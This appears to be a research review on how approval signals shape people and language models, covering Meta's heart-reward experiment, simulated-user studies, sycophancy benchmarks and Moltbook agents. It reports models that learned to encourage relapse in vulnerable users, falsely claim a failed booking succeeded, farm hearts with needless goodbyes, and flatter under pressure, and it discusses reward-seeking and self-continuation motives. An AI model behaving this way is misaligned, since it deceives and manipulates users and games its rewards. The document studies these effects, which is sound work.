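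The researchers considered hearts, thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, and chose hearts partly because they best predicted whether new users would come back. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of answers a person hearted on the first day was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-ups. These are correlations, and people who like a chatbot may both give hearts and return, whether or not the particular answers they heart are good.

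They then trained a reward model on a million answers, a tenth of which had hearts, to predict the chance that an answer would get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. They next trained three versions of Llama 3 70B, all with a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward. The versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

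| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts given | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent increase means about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000, and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7 per cent increase is less certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 to 19 per cent. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person can send many.

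The models trained for hearts wrote in a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks, and their answers stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Safety scores fell somewhat. The reward model also tended to give lower scores to refusals, including appropriate ones, because people seldom give them hearts.

Han and colleagues chose hearts because they correlated with users coming back, but the version with the most weight on hearts learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. When one user typed gibberish, the model wished them a fantastic day and kept saying goodbye each time they typed more. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

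The three versions differed only in the weight on hearts, so that weight must have caused the differences between them. This is approval drift if the lower helpfulness scores reflect a real loss. Those scores came from another reward model, trained on the choices of expert annotators, so they partly reflect the difference between pleasing users and pleasing annotators. The needless goodbyes are a clearer loss, since they serve only to attract hearts. But Han and colleagues did not test whether the models endorsed more false beliefs, so their experiment shows drift toward cheerfulness, not necessarily toward sycophancy.

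### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Researchers can't ethically train a model on real people in conversations where the answer that wins approval could do serious harm. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) therefore used language models to play the users. The researchers started with a version of Llama 3 8B that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to simulated users, who rated its answers, and the researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

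In one setting, people told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to a drug, and gave high ratings if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the model began to encourage them. In another setting, the model tried to book a trip for the user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

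Most people would presumably not thank a therapist for encouraging a relapse, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent of users approving of such encouragement. The model learned to encourage relapse in those users and to give nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify those users from background information that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result held when the descriptions left out gullibility.

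Training on users' approval favours a model that treats users differently according to what they approve of. Suppose 98 users in 100 approve only of sound advice and 2 approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice gets 98 approvals, and encouraging everyone gets 2. A model that can distinguish the two groups can get all 100 by giving each group what it approves of, so the majority's good judgement doesn't protect the other two users.

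Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix safety data into the training. This barely reduced the harmful advice, even when safety data made up as much as 75 per cent of the total, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. The other was to have GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. This often helped, though no version they tried worked best in every case. In the booking experiment, it stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather.

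Models trained on the harmful feedback often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2 per cent of users had given such feedback, the scores did not change. A model can therefore have a low average score for sycophancy or toxicity and still treat vulnerable people badly.

The researchers also let the therapy model write out its reasoning before it answered. The model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and rarely stated a harmful motive. This gives little support to the idea that the model was aiming for approval, but it doesn't rule the idea out, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its answer.

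The experiment is strong evidence of how training on this kind of feedback affects models, and the researchers found similar effects in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But it provides little evidence of how common such feedback is, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made users reward bad advice. They also acknowledge that some of the scenarios are unrealistic.

### Sycophancy before preference training

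Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning started. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed this up in three families of open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After each stage of training, they tested whether a model dropped correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions, and protected users' self-image when giving advice.

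Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After instruction training, models already scored at least 92 per cent as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. In OLMo 3, the largest increase in agreement with users' opinions, from 82 to 94 per cent, came in a stage after preference training that rewards answers a program can check.

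Sharma's observation therefore holds well beyond Claude 2, and it is no longer reasonable to assume that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in every model. But the result is limited evidence about users' approval, partly because people did not choose the preferred answers in OLMo 3's data. Yang and colleagues also point out that many of the examples used in instruction training were written by larger models that had been through preference training themselves, so some approval could have entered that way. They could not trace it because the larger models' developers have not published their training in detail.

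### How sycophantic are current models?

Newer models are still sycophantic under pressure, although the rates vary widely. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in September 2026. In each of 390 conversations, a simulated user sent five messages and kept pressing for a preferred answer, for example by insisting or describing personal distress. An automated judge decided whether the model gave in, praised too much or otherwise departed from the evidence.

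Grok 4.6 failed in 26 per cent of the conversations, GPT-6 Astra in 27 per cent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64 per cent. About a third of the failures were severe. The judge located 94 per cent of the failures after the model's first reply, so a single-message test would have missed most of them. When the researchers instructed the models to put accuracy first, the failure rate fell to 3 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 7 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the models could evidently answer more honestly than they did by default.

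These rates overstate how often models fail in ordinary conversations because Pulipaka and colleagues made two versions of each scenario and, where they could, kept one on which a model had failed. Results also depend on the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of another benchmark, cites evidence that phrasing a user's view as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes the measured sycophancy. In the single-message test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, which used mostly older models, inappropriate agreement without a profile ranged from 0.2 to 48 per cent.

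A low rate can also occur because a model resists correction as well as pressure. Yao and colleagues found that fine-tuning makes models hold all their answers more firmly, including the wrong ones. This does not seem to explain the low rates in *FIGS*, because the judge never recorded a model refusing to change its mind when the user supplied good evidence. None of these rates shows which part of a model's training was responsible. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since the test.

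### Which cases show that approval was the cause?

The Meta experiment is the strongest evidence that real users' approval can cause drift, because it changed only the weight on hearts. The experiments with simulated users are evidence that approval can cause much worse behaviour, provided that some real people would reward it. The automated judge caused a small increase in unwarranted agreement, but no user's approval was involved.

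Claude 2 fits the account less well. Some kinds of sycophancy increased while it trained on a reward based partly on human preferences, but Sharma and colleagues had no training run with a different reward for comparison. GPT-4o also fits, and its failure was more serious than needless goodbyes, but OpenAI introduced the reward from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alongside other changes. OpenAI could make this case much more informative by training the same update without that reward and publishing the difference.

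## Are people and models learning in the same way?

People and language models both shift toward what wins approval, but they probably learn to do so in different ways. Under enough simplifying assumptions, the same formula describes a person who has learned from likes and a model after preference-based fine-tuning. Most of those assumptions don't hold for people, and some of them change the result considerably. Researchers have studied likes and fine-tuning with separate equations, so the example that combines them here is an illustration, not a research finding.

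### Candid and pleasing reviews

Suppose Nora starts reviewing the cafés in her town. Each review is either candid or pleasing, and a pleasing review praises a café more than she thinks it deserves. At first, 30 per cent of her reviews are pleasing. Candid reviews get 10 likes on average, and pleasing ones get 15.

As with her jokes, Nora keeps an expected number of likes, E, for each kind of review. After each post, she adjusts E for that kind by a fraction of the prediction error. This fraction is her learning rate, α.

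She then chooses her next review by a softmax rule, which turns estimates into probabilities:

P(pleasing) = b_p × e^(λE_p) / (b_p × e^(λE_p) + b_c × e^(λE_c)).

Here p and c stand for pleasing and candid, and λ is her sensitivity to likes. Her prior tendency, b, is the share of each kind she would post if she expected the same likes from both, in this case 0.3 and 0.7. With λ at 0.2, this is the same rule as for her jokes and photographs, with the prior tendency added.

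Suppose she first expects 10 likes from either kind of review, and α is 0.1. A pleasing review that gets 15 likes raises her estimate to 10.5 and the chance that her next review is pleasing from 30 to 32 per cent. After ten such reviews the chance is 45 per cent, and after thirty it is 53 per cent. The increases get smaller because her errors shrink. Once she expects 15 likes, reviews that get more than she expected balance those that get fewer, and the chance settles at 54 per cent.

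In general, if the feedback is stable, each estimate settles at the true average, r, and the long-run probability of each kind of review is

P = b × e^(λr) / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. This has the same form as the best policy in preference-based fine-tuning. Nora's prior tendency takes the place of the starting policy, her sensitivity takes the place of the optimisation strength (β), and average likes take the place of the reward model's score. Even the numbers agree with the earlier example of a model that came to endorse users' mistakes 54 per cent of the time, because 0.2 × 5 likes and 2 × 0.5 points both equal 1.

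The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the exponential has a different source in each case. In fine-tuning it follows from the penalty that developers chose, while in Nora's case it is built into the softmax rule. Any shift toward pleasing reviews would fit some value of λ, so a final share of 54 per cent would confirm nothing by itself. A better test would be to change the likes. If pleasing reviews led by 10 likes instead of 5, their share should reach 76 per cent under the formula.

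The derivation needs all of these assumptions:

- Every review is one of two kinds, and reviews of the same kind are interchangeable.
- The average likes for each kind never change, whatever Nora posts.
- She starts by expecting the same from both kinds and learns only from her own likes.
- Each like is worth the same to her, however many she gets.
- Her prior tendency and her sensitivity stay fixed.
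- She keeps posting both kinds indefinitely, and her pace doesn't matter.
- Her learning rate shrinks over time, so that luck averages out.

The last assumption matters because, if α stays at 0.1, Nora's expectations will be too low on average, especially for the kind of review she posts less. A run of bad luck with pleasing reviews will make her post fewer of them, so she will take longer to find out that her estimate is too low. She will correct an estimate that is too high much sooner, because it leads her to post more of that kind.

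Fine-tuning can also use prediction errors. PPO usually compares an answer's score with an estimate of the expected score and makes the answer more likely if its score is higher. But PPO adjusts the policy directly and, unlike Nora, doesn't keep a separate estimate for each kind of answer. DPO learns from pairs of answers and doesn't need an estimate of expected reward.

### Pace and surprise

The best evidence that people learn from likes by prediction errors concerns when they post, so applying that rule to Nora's reviews extends it to what people write. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that users may treat posts with different content as separate actions, each with its own pattern of rewards. Chatbots, by contrast, reply when someone sends a prompt, so training can change what they write but not when they write it.

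Nora's rule also treats good and bad surprises alike, but people may not. In Brady and colleagues' Twitter data, only good surprises had a consistent effect on outrage. Posting latency may show a similar difference. When Turner and colleagues gave each user separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, people who posted more often adjusted less to getting fewer likes than expected, though this version of the model was not the best fit in that sample.

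If Nora learned only from good surprises, her expectations could rise but never fall. Suppose her candid reviews always get 10 likes, and her pleasing ones get either 2 or 16, with an average of 9. She would come to expect 16 likes from a pleasing review, so she would favour pleasing reviews even though they get fewer likes on average. Strong optimisation can also make a language model favour rare high scores, but that is because the model can learn to write the particular answers that get them, whereas Nora would only be overestimating how many likes her pleasing reviews get on average.

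### Habits that move

Nora's prior tendency resembles a habit, and like the starting policy, a habit holds back change. But a habit shifts as behaviour changes, while developers keep the starting policy fixed throughout a training run, so the penalty always pulls the model back toward that same policy. Turner and colleagues base their definition of habit on the psychologist Edward Thorndike's view that people tend to repeat actions they have often taken. Their model averages habit with reward learning, whereas the fine-tuning formula multiplies the influences of the starting policy and reward.

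These differences matter in the long run, even with the same likes and the same sensitivity.

| How Nora's habit works | Long-run share of pleasing reviews |
|---|---|
| It stays fixed and multiplies the effect of likes, as in fine-tuning | 54% |
| It follows her behaviour and averages with the effect of likes, as in the model of posting latency | 73% |
| It follows her behaviour and multiplies the effect of likes | Approaches 100% |

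In the second case, likes alone would lead Nora to post pleasing reviews 73 per cent of the time. Her habit delays this change but doesn't reduce it, because the habit itself gradually moves to 73 per cent. In the third case, each shift becomes the starting point for the next, as when a company keeps retraining its latest model on the same kind of ratings.

Turner and colleagues did not study content or compare averaging with multiplying. If people's habits about content also follow their behaviour, likes could eventually change people more than the fine-tuning formula suggests, though slowly.

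### Examples before approval

In instruction training, language models learn to imitate example answers, regardless of how anyone would rate those answers. People can also learn norms without feedback. Brady and colleagues' experiments fit this comparison at first, because people who had seen a feed of outraged posts favoured outrage on their first choice.

The next result fits less well. In Nora's formula, likes multiply the odds by the same factor whatever her prior tendency, but in the experiments, likes had less effect on people who had seen the outraged feed, probably because the feed had already taught them what to expect. In Nora's terms, examples change E as well as b. In fine-tuning, by contrast, example answers shape the starting policy, while the scores come from a separate reward model.

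Another difference is that developers generally finish instruction training before they start preference training, whereas Nora may scroll through other people's reviews and check the likes on her own in the same five minutes. Platforms show people what others have liked, so the reviews she sees are partly the result of earlier approval. Similarly, a language model's example answers can come from another model that has already had preference training.

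### A live audience

Suppose Nora's following grows tenfold but its tastes stay the same, so candid reviews get 100 likes and pleasing ones get 150. If each like still counts as much as before, the formula predicts that more than 99.9 per cent of her reviews will become pleasing. If she cares only about the ratio between the two numbers, the share of pleasing reviews will stay at 54 per cent.

People are probably closer to the second case. Lindström and colleagues found signs that each extra like means less to someone with many followers. The Twitter users in the later study also had very different audiences. In the second sample, the typical user averaged about one like per post, while one user averaged more than 32,000. A single like probably didn't mean the same to both. Neither study tested how the size of a following changes the effect of likes on content.

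A reward model doesn't have this problem because its scores depend on the proportion of raters who prefer an answer. A pleasing answer scores higher by the same margin whether 62 of 100 raters prefer it or 620 of 1,000.

Nora's followers may also tire of praise. If the advantage of pleasing reviews shrinks by one like for every 10 percentage points their share rises above 30 per cent, she will settle at 46 per cent instead of 54. If critical readers leave and café owners replace them, the advantage might grow at that rate instead, and she would settle at 74 per cent.

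Shapira and colleagues assume a fixed reward, which is reasonable for a single training run. But a frozen reward model gives an answer the same score no matter how often it appears. Meta's reward model kept scoring goodbyes highly, while a user who was sick of them could have stopped giving hearts.

Finally, if nobody likes Nora's candid reviews, she can give up reviewing or find a forum that appreciates them. Language models in training have to produce something for every prompt, and even a refusal gets a score. Because people can leave, a platform's users can seem to have learned to please even when none of them has changed. Suppose 100 people write only candid reviews and 100 write only pleasing ones. If half of the candid reviewers and a fifth of the pleasing ones leave, pleasing reviewers will make up 62 per cent of those who remain.

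### Praise as a message

Psychologists have often assumed that praise changes behaviour through the same kind of learning as food or money. In experiments on praise and blame published in 2019, Ho and colleagues questioned that assumption and tested a rival view, that people use praise to communicate. On this view, a child who gets sweets for using the toilet should conclude that using the toilet is correct, not just that it is a good way to get sweets.

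Nora's choice between two kinds of review can't show which of these views is right, because under either view she will post more of whichever kind gets more likes. Ho and colleagues point out that any task with a single choice has this limitation, so they designed a task with several steps.

In one experiment, volunteers taught a virtual dog to walk along a path to a house without stepping on the flowerbeds, which took four moves. They could respond to each move with a mild shock, scolding, nothing, praise or treats. If a teacher praises every correct step, a dog that takes praise to mean that the step was right will learn the route. A dog that tries to collect as much praise as possible will do better by walking back and forth, as Klassen's bicycle did for the same reason, because it can earn praise for the same step repeatedly.

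In the first experiment, 39 teachers responded to 24 separate moves, and 36 of them gave feedback that a praise-collecting dog could exploit by going round in a loop. Ho and colleagues also asked the teachers which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would prefer to no feedback. Many of these 36 teachers were rewarding loops that, by their own answers, a dog would enjoy.

In the second set of experiments, the dog appeared to improve over several days. Teachers praised correct steps less over time, as they should if they were using reinforcement, but they cut back slowly and didn't stop. After the dog had followed the route perfectly for two days, a loop through the flowerbeds still earned more reward than punishment. In a longer version, after seven perfect days, the loop's rewards no longer clearly outweighed its punishments.

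In the third set, 540 people taught programs that actually learned from their feedback. They could teach every kind of program to stay on the path, but they were much better at getting a program to enter the house if it treated feedback as a message. The programs that maximised reward often stayed on the path and collected praise, and the teachers didn't respond by praising them less. The results were similar when the pupil was a virtual four-year-old boy instead of a dog.

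This is strong evidence that people tend to give praise as a message, at least to virtual pupils in short sessions, but weaker evidence about how people respond to praise. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) address that question more directly in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*. They found that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one, which makes little sense if punishment works only by hurting.

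Other evidence favours the reinforcement view. Praise and a good reputation activate some of the same brain areas as food and money. Ho and colleagues reply that the brain might first work out what praise means and then store the result like any other reward. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* defends the older view with a deliberately simple definition of a norm as a regularity in behaviour. Such a norm could spread through approval even if nobody understood the approval as a message.

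The two views make different predictions about Nora in the long run. The message-reading programs in the path task use Bayesian inference, multiplying the probability of each possible target behaviour by how well it explains the feedback. Suppose Nora starts out thinking that her followers are equally likely to want pleasing or candid reviews, and that a pleasing review has a 60 per cent chance of getting more likes than usual if they want pleasing ones and a 40 per cent chance if they want candid ones. Each success multiplies the odds that they want pleasing reviews by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Once she has had ten more successes than failures, she will be 98 per cent sure that they want pleasing reviews, and further likes will barely change her belief.

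If Nora then does whatever her followers want, she will post only pleasing reviews, while the reward-learning Nora stops at 54 per cent. But she may understand what they want and decide not to do it. The programs could not refuse, because Ho and colleagues built them to do what they inferred the teacher wanted.

Likes also don't fit the idea of teaching well, since most followers aren't trying to teach Nora anything. A like may be a greeting, or a kindness to a friend. The meaning of praise can also depend on who gives it. Ho and colleagues describe earlier research in which learners took praise as a bad sign, and criticism as a good one, if they believed the teacher already knew how able they were. Simple reinforcement does not explain why praise would discourage someone.

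This is more troubling for ratings. If people give approval as a message and developers train a model to maximize it, the model is like the dog that walks back and forth. The needless goodbyes of Meta's chatbot are a plausible example, if people who gave a heart as they left meant it as a thank-you.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe a related mistake in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. Reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. Omar might give an encouraging reply a thumbs-up because he thinks encouragement will help him finish a good plan. A model that maximises thumbs-ups will encourage him even when a warning would help more.

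Literal loops require more than one step. If training adds up the approval from a whole conversation, and Omar gives a thumbs-up whenever the model fixes a mistake, the model could get more approval by making extra mistakes to fix. If training credits each answer only with its own rating, the model has no such incentive. This prediction comes from the path task and would need its own test.

### Does reinforcement create a desire for approval?

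Alex Turner, an AI researcher (not the Georgia Turner who led the Twitter study), argued in 2022 that training a system with reward doesn't in itself make the system want reward. Reward changes a system by strengthening whatever processes led to the reward. If someone presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the robot's network is processing information about the rubbish and the bin just before each reward. Training therefore strengthens its ways of recognising rubbish and moving it, but not necessarily any processing related to the button.

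If the robot later learned what the button did, it might still choose not to press it. Pressing the button would train the robot to press buttons, and a robot that aims to clear up rubbish has a reason to avoid losing that aim.

Alex Turner argues that training selects equally for anything that reliably comes with reward, so selecting systems that get a lot of reward doesn't necessarily select systems that want it. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, training favours going to red objects as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim.

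Omar's thumbs-up is ambiguous in the same way. It could strengthen a tendency to praise business plans, agree with users, sound warm or do whatever gets a thumbs-up. All four might earn the same ratings in training, so we can't tell from high ratings which one the model has learned.

Alex Turner has since conceded a weakness in the argument, which assumed that a learner knows nothing about reward when training begins. Language models have already read a great deal about reward and AI training, so preference training could strengthen reasoning about how to please raters from the start. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022 but still doubts that ordinary training will produce a model that cares mainly about reward, partly because Claude hardly ever tampered with its own reward in an Anthropic experiment, even after training that had nudged it toward doing so.

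*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a reply to the original argument, accepts its main claims but narrows them. The people who build a model are trying to raise its reward, whatever the model's own goals are. A company can therefore seek approval through a model that doesn't seek it. For example, OpenAI's decision to release an update that users liked would have favoured flattery even if the model flattered people only out of habit.

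Other critics reply that the motive hardly matters if a model finds unintended ways to score well. That is often true during training, but models with different motives can behave differently when circumstances change. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes several motives. One system might care about the reward for its current action, while another might care about being the system a company chooses to deploy, even if that means giving up reward. *Fitness-Seekers* treats rote tricks for scoring well as a separate problem.

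Suppose a model learns that its developer will soon replace any version that flatters people. If it wants to stay in use, it should start to criticise Omar's plan. If it cares only about his next thumbs-up, it will go on flattering him, but so would a model that flatters out of habit. This test could therefore detect a desire to stay in use but not a desire for thumbs-ups.

People may not need to learn a desire for approval. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain might guide the design of AI, proposes that people have an innate drive he calls "approval reward". It makes them feel pleasure when someone they like or admire feels good about them, and displeasure when that person feels bad about them. Imagining the person's reaction produces a weaker version of the feeling. Byrnes suspects that many people get small doses of it thousands of times a day by picturing how they look to others.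 He uses the drive to explain why people seek credit and status, avoid blame, follow norms and feel proud.

Together, the two arguments suggest how likes might strengthen a desire for approval in people. If Nora pictures her friends' reactions before she posts, then by Alex Turner's reasoning their likes will strengthen that habit. Byrnes's account also implies that a like from someone she admires should count for more than one from a stranger. Her formula leaves this out, as do reward models that treat all raters alike.

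The account is speculative. It depends on groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem that scientists have not yet identified. People's pride and embarrassment fit it well, but they might also fit a desire for approval that children learn from their parents.

One reader objected that the drive explains why people follow norms but not why they began to punish others for breaking them. Criticising a liar wins approval only if onlookers already see such criticism as a sign of honesty. Byrnes replied that people first got angry with those who made their lives worse, and onlookers learned to infer people's values from their anger. People could then win approval by showing anger at the right things.

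In a follow-up, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes discusses a disagreement about AI. Some theorists expect powerful AI systems to pursue their goals ruthlessly, while others point out that neither people nor current language models behave like that. Byrnes thinks ruthlessness seems so alien to people partly because they have approval reward, which a future AI system might lack. He does not claim that giving AI systems this drive would make them safe. Another reader pointed out that the drive works only if the system cares about the right people's approval.

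### Which predictions carry over?

Some predictions have support from both people and models, while others depend on features that only one of them has.

| Prediction | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour shifts toward what earns more approval | Yes, for some people | Random awards changed what some Reddit users wrote, and a reward for hearts changed Meta's chatbot |
| Examples change behaviour before any approval arrives | Yes | An outraged feed changed people's first choices, and some models were sycophantic after instruction training |
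| More approval makes the next post come sooner | No | People choose when to post, but chatbots wait for a prompt |
| Approval changes the odds by the same factor whatever examples came first | Probably not | Likes had less effect on people who had seen an outraged feed |
| The starting tendency permanently limits the change | Probably not | Developers fix the starting policy during a training run, but people's habits follow their behaviour |
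| Doubling the lead in approval squares its effect on the odds | Untested in people | It follows from the formula for a model's best policy, but for people it is only an assumption |
| A larger audience with the same tastes has no further effect | Untested for what people post | Reward models learn from proportions, but people see the number of likes |
| The learner exploits praise for individual steps | Untested in people | Reward-maximising programs did so in the path task, where people were only the teachers |
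| Reinforcement creates a desire for approval | Untested in both | Several motives would produce the same behaviour, and people may have the desire from birth |

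## Do AI agents respond to upvotes?

AI agents respond strongly to some kinds of approval, but there is little good evidence that upvotes change what they post. An AI agent is a language model that can act without a person prompting each step, for example by reading a forum and writing on it. On a forum with votes, an agent, like Nora, publishes something, receives a score, and then chooses when to post again. Agents can therefore be compared with people more directly than models trained on ratings can.

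Agents would have to learn differently from those models, though. Training on ratings changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. The weights normally stay fixed while an agent is in use, so votes can affect its later posts only through its context, the text it processes when it writes. That text can include instructions, recent posts and notes the agent saved earlier.

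### From a vote to the next post

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, works much like Reddit, except that AI agents write the posts and cast the votes while people watch. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) counted about 185,000 agents that posted or commented in the site's first eight months. They cite a security firm's finding that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered accounts. The agents run on OpenClaw, a program that keeps an agent's personality, memory and rules in text files, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026).

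Suppose Omar sets up an agent to post about running a small business. Its post on invoices gets no upvotes, and its joke about accountants gets 40. The votes can lead to more jokes only if the agent looks up the scores, still has them in its context or memory file when it next writes, and treats them as a reason to change what it writes.

Many agents may never have looked at the votes on their posts. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) compared archived copies of the checklist that agents fetch from Moltbook and follow, usually every 30 minutes. Until about 1 March 2026, the checklist had no step telling agents to check their own posts for replies, and 91 per cent of post authors never commented in their own threads. The two main studies of how agents respond to votes both use data from before that step was added.

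Agents do seem to follow the checklist. The March version included an instruction not to post just because some time had passed, and posts per day then fell by 48 per cent, though Zerhoudi and colleagues had only four days of data afterwards. So text can change an agent's behaviour quickly if it reaches the agent's context.

The votes on Moltbook also come from models. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes instructions for an agent to upvote every post and comment it finds interesting. Even if agents clearly responded to upvotes, they would mostly be responding to approval from other models, not from people.

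### Do posts move toward what won votes?

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether an agent's posts become more like its successful ones and less like its failures. They split each agent's posts, in order, into groups of ten. From each group, they picked the three posts with the highest scores (upvotes minus downvotes) and the three with the lowest. They used a language model to turn each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for posts with similar meanings.

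Averaging the embeddings of several posts gives their centre. Li and colleagues calculated the centres of the top three posts, the bottom three, all ten, and the next ten. The distance between two centres is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 when they point in the same direction. The test uses two changes in distance:

Δ_top = distance(next ten, top three) − distance(current ten, top three)

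Δ_bottom = distance(next ten, bottom three) − distance(current ten, bottom three)

net progress = Δ_bottom − Δ_top.

Suppose the top three posts by Omar's agent are jokes, the bottom three are about invoices, and the centre of all ten posts is 0.30 from each group. If the next ten posts include more jokes, their centre might be 0.22 from the jokes and 0.35 from the invoices. Then Δ_top is −0.08, Δ_bottom is 0.05, and net progress is 0.13. If the agent had switched to pensions instead, both distances might have risen by 0.10, and net progress would be zero. A change of subject therefore counts as a response to votes only if it moves the agent's posts toward the top posts relative to the bottom ones.

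To see how much progress would arise by chance, the researchers shuffled the scores within each group of ten and repeated the calculation. The real results centred on zero and overlapped almost completely with the shuffled ones. They found the same when they compared short sequences of words instead of meanings. They concluded that agents ignore community feedback.

The test is well designed, but it could miss a response to upvotes. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 54 per cent of posts got no upvotes. If all ten posts in a group have the same score, the choice of a top three is arbitrary, so the real result can't differ systematically from the shuffled one. Many such groups would hide an effect in the others.

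The test also requires at least 20 posts per agent, so it over-represents agents that post a lot. Among the 100 most active agents still running near the end of Zerhoudi and colleagues' study, about a quarter of the gaps between actions were shorter than a second, which leaves no time for votes to arrive. Votes were also a poor guide to what to write, so an agent that examined its scores might reasonably have disregarded them. The correlation between a post's length and its upvotes was only 0.06, and including a link made even less difference.

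### More posts after a popular one

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *MoltNet*, using data on 148,000 agents up to the end of February. They compared each agent's activity before and after its most upvoted post.

They first calculated the share of each agent's posts that came after its peak, and treated a share above 50 per cent as a sign that the reward had led to more posting. They ranked about 45,000 agents by karma, a running total of the approval each has received. The average share fell from about 60 per cent among agents with the most karma to about 35 per cent in the middle of the ranking, where agents had a karma of 5. Below that, the share fluctuated widely. So even by this standard, many agents posted less after their peak than before it.

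The standard is also wrong. Suppose votes have no effect, and any of an agent's n posts is equally likely to be its peak. On average, (n − 1)/2 posts will come after the peak, which is a share of

(n − 1)/(2n).

That gives 33 per cent for an agent with three posts, 43 per cent for one with seven (the average in the dataset), and nearly 50 per cent for one with a hundred. An average of 35 per cent is about what we would expect from agents that wrote three or four posts and ignored votes. A comparison with a randomly chosen post by the same agent would have revealed this, but Feng and colleagues did not make one.

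Changes to the platform could explain the 60 per cent instead. On 5 February, Moltbook's checklist began telling agents to check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours. The share of posts that got any comment then fell from 90 to 32 per cent, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. If upvotes also became scarcer, agents' most upvoted posts would tend to be early ones, followed by many more posts. Agents that kept posting after their peak also had more chances to gain karma, so heavy posting may have caused high karma rather than resulted from it.

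Feng and colleagues also took 9,214 agents that had a written persona, such as a description of their interests, and measured how similar each agent's posts were to its persona. After the peak, similarity fell for 71 per cent of these agents, and the average dropped from 0.345 to 0.256. But in an analysis that did not take peaks into account, they also found that agents moved away from their personas over their first week, perhaps because agents introduce themselves in their first posts and then move on to other subjects.

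A surge in token trading makes both measures harder to interpret. Short coded messages for trading a token called mbc-20 made up 57 per cent of all posts in the dataset, and 96 per cent of those on 9 February. Suppose an agent wrote about its interests for a week, won a few upvotes, and then joined the trading. It would seem to post more after its peak and to abandon its persona, whether or not the upvotes had affected it. Feng and colleagues don't describe removing these messages from either measure.

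The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do, because an agent can move away from its persona without moving toward what won votes. Only Li and colleagues tested whether agents moved toward what won votes, so their result is better evidence of whether agents respond to upvotes. It suggests that most prolific agents did not adapt much, though a minority might have.

In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) describe a self-reinforcing loop in which agreeable posts attract upvotes and agents shift further toward seeking approval. They did not test this, and some of their observations count against it. They saw little evidence of lasting memory in the agents, and the tone of posts hardly varied between communities. They attribute much of the agreeable tone to the models' training, which would produce it without any votes.

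### What a sound test would need

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by giving out upvotes at random, as others did with awards on Reddit. They could run their own agents on a forum and use Li and colleagues' measure to check whether later posts became more like the upvoted ones. They could also check logs of each agent's context to see whether it had seen the votes. The models, instructions and posting schedule would have to stay the same throughout.

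Clearing some agents' contexts and memory files partway through would test whether votes affect behavior only through context. If they do, these agents should go back to posting as they did at the start. The researchers could also tell half of the agents to seek upvotes and give the rest no such goal. If only the agents with the goal adapted, that would mean agents can learn from votes but don't do so by default.

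Later records from Moltbook would be a partial substitute. De Marzo and colleagues found that activity peaked during the launch, at about 124,000 active agents a week, and then declined slowly. Data from the quieter months would at least exclude the February trading.

### When winning approval is the task

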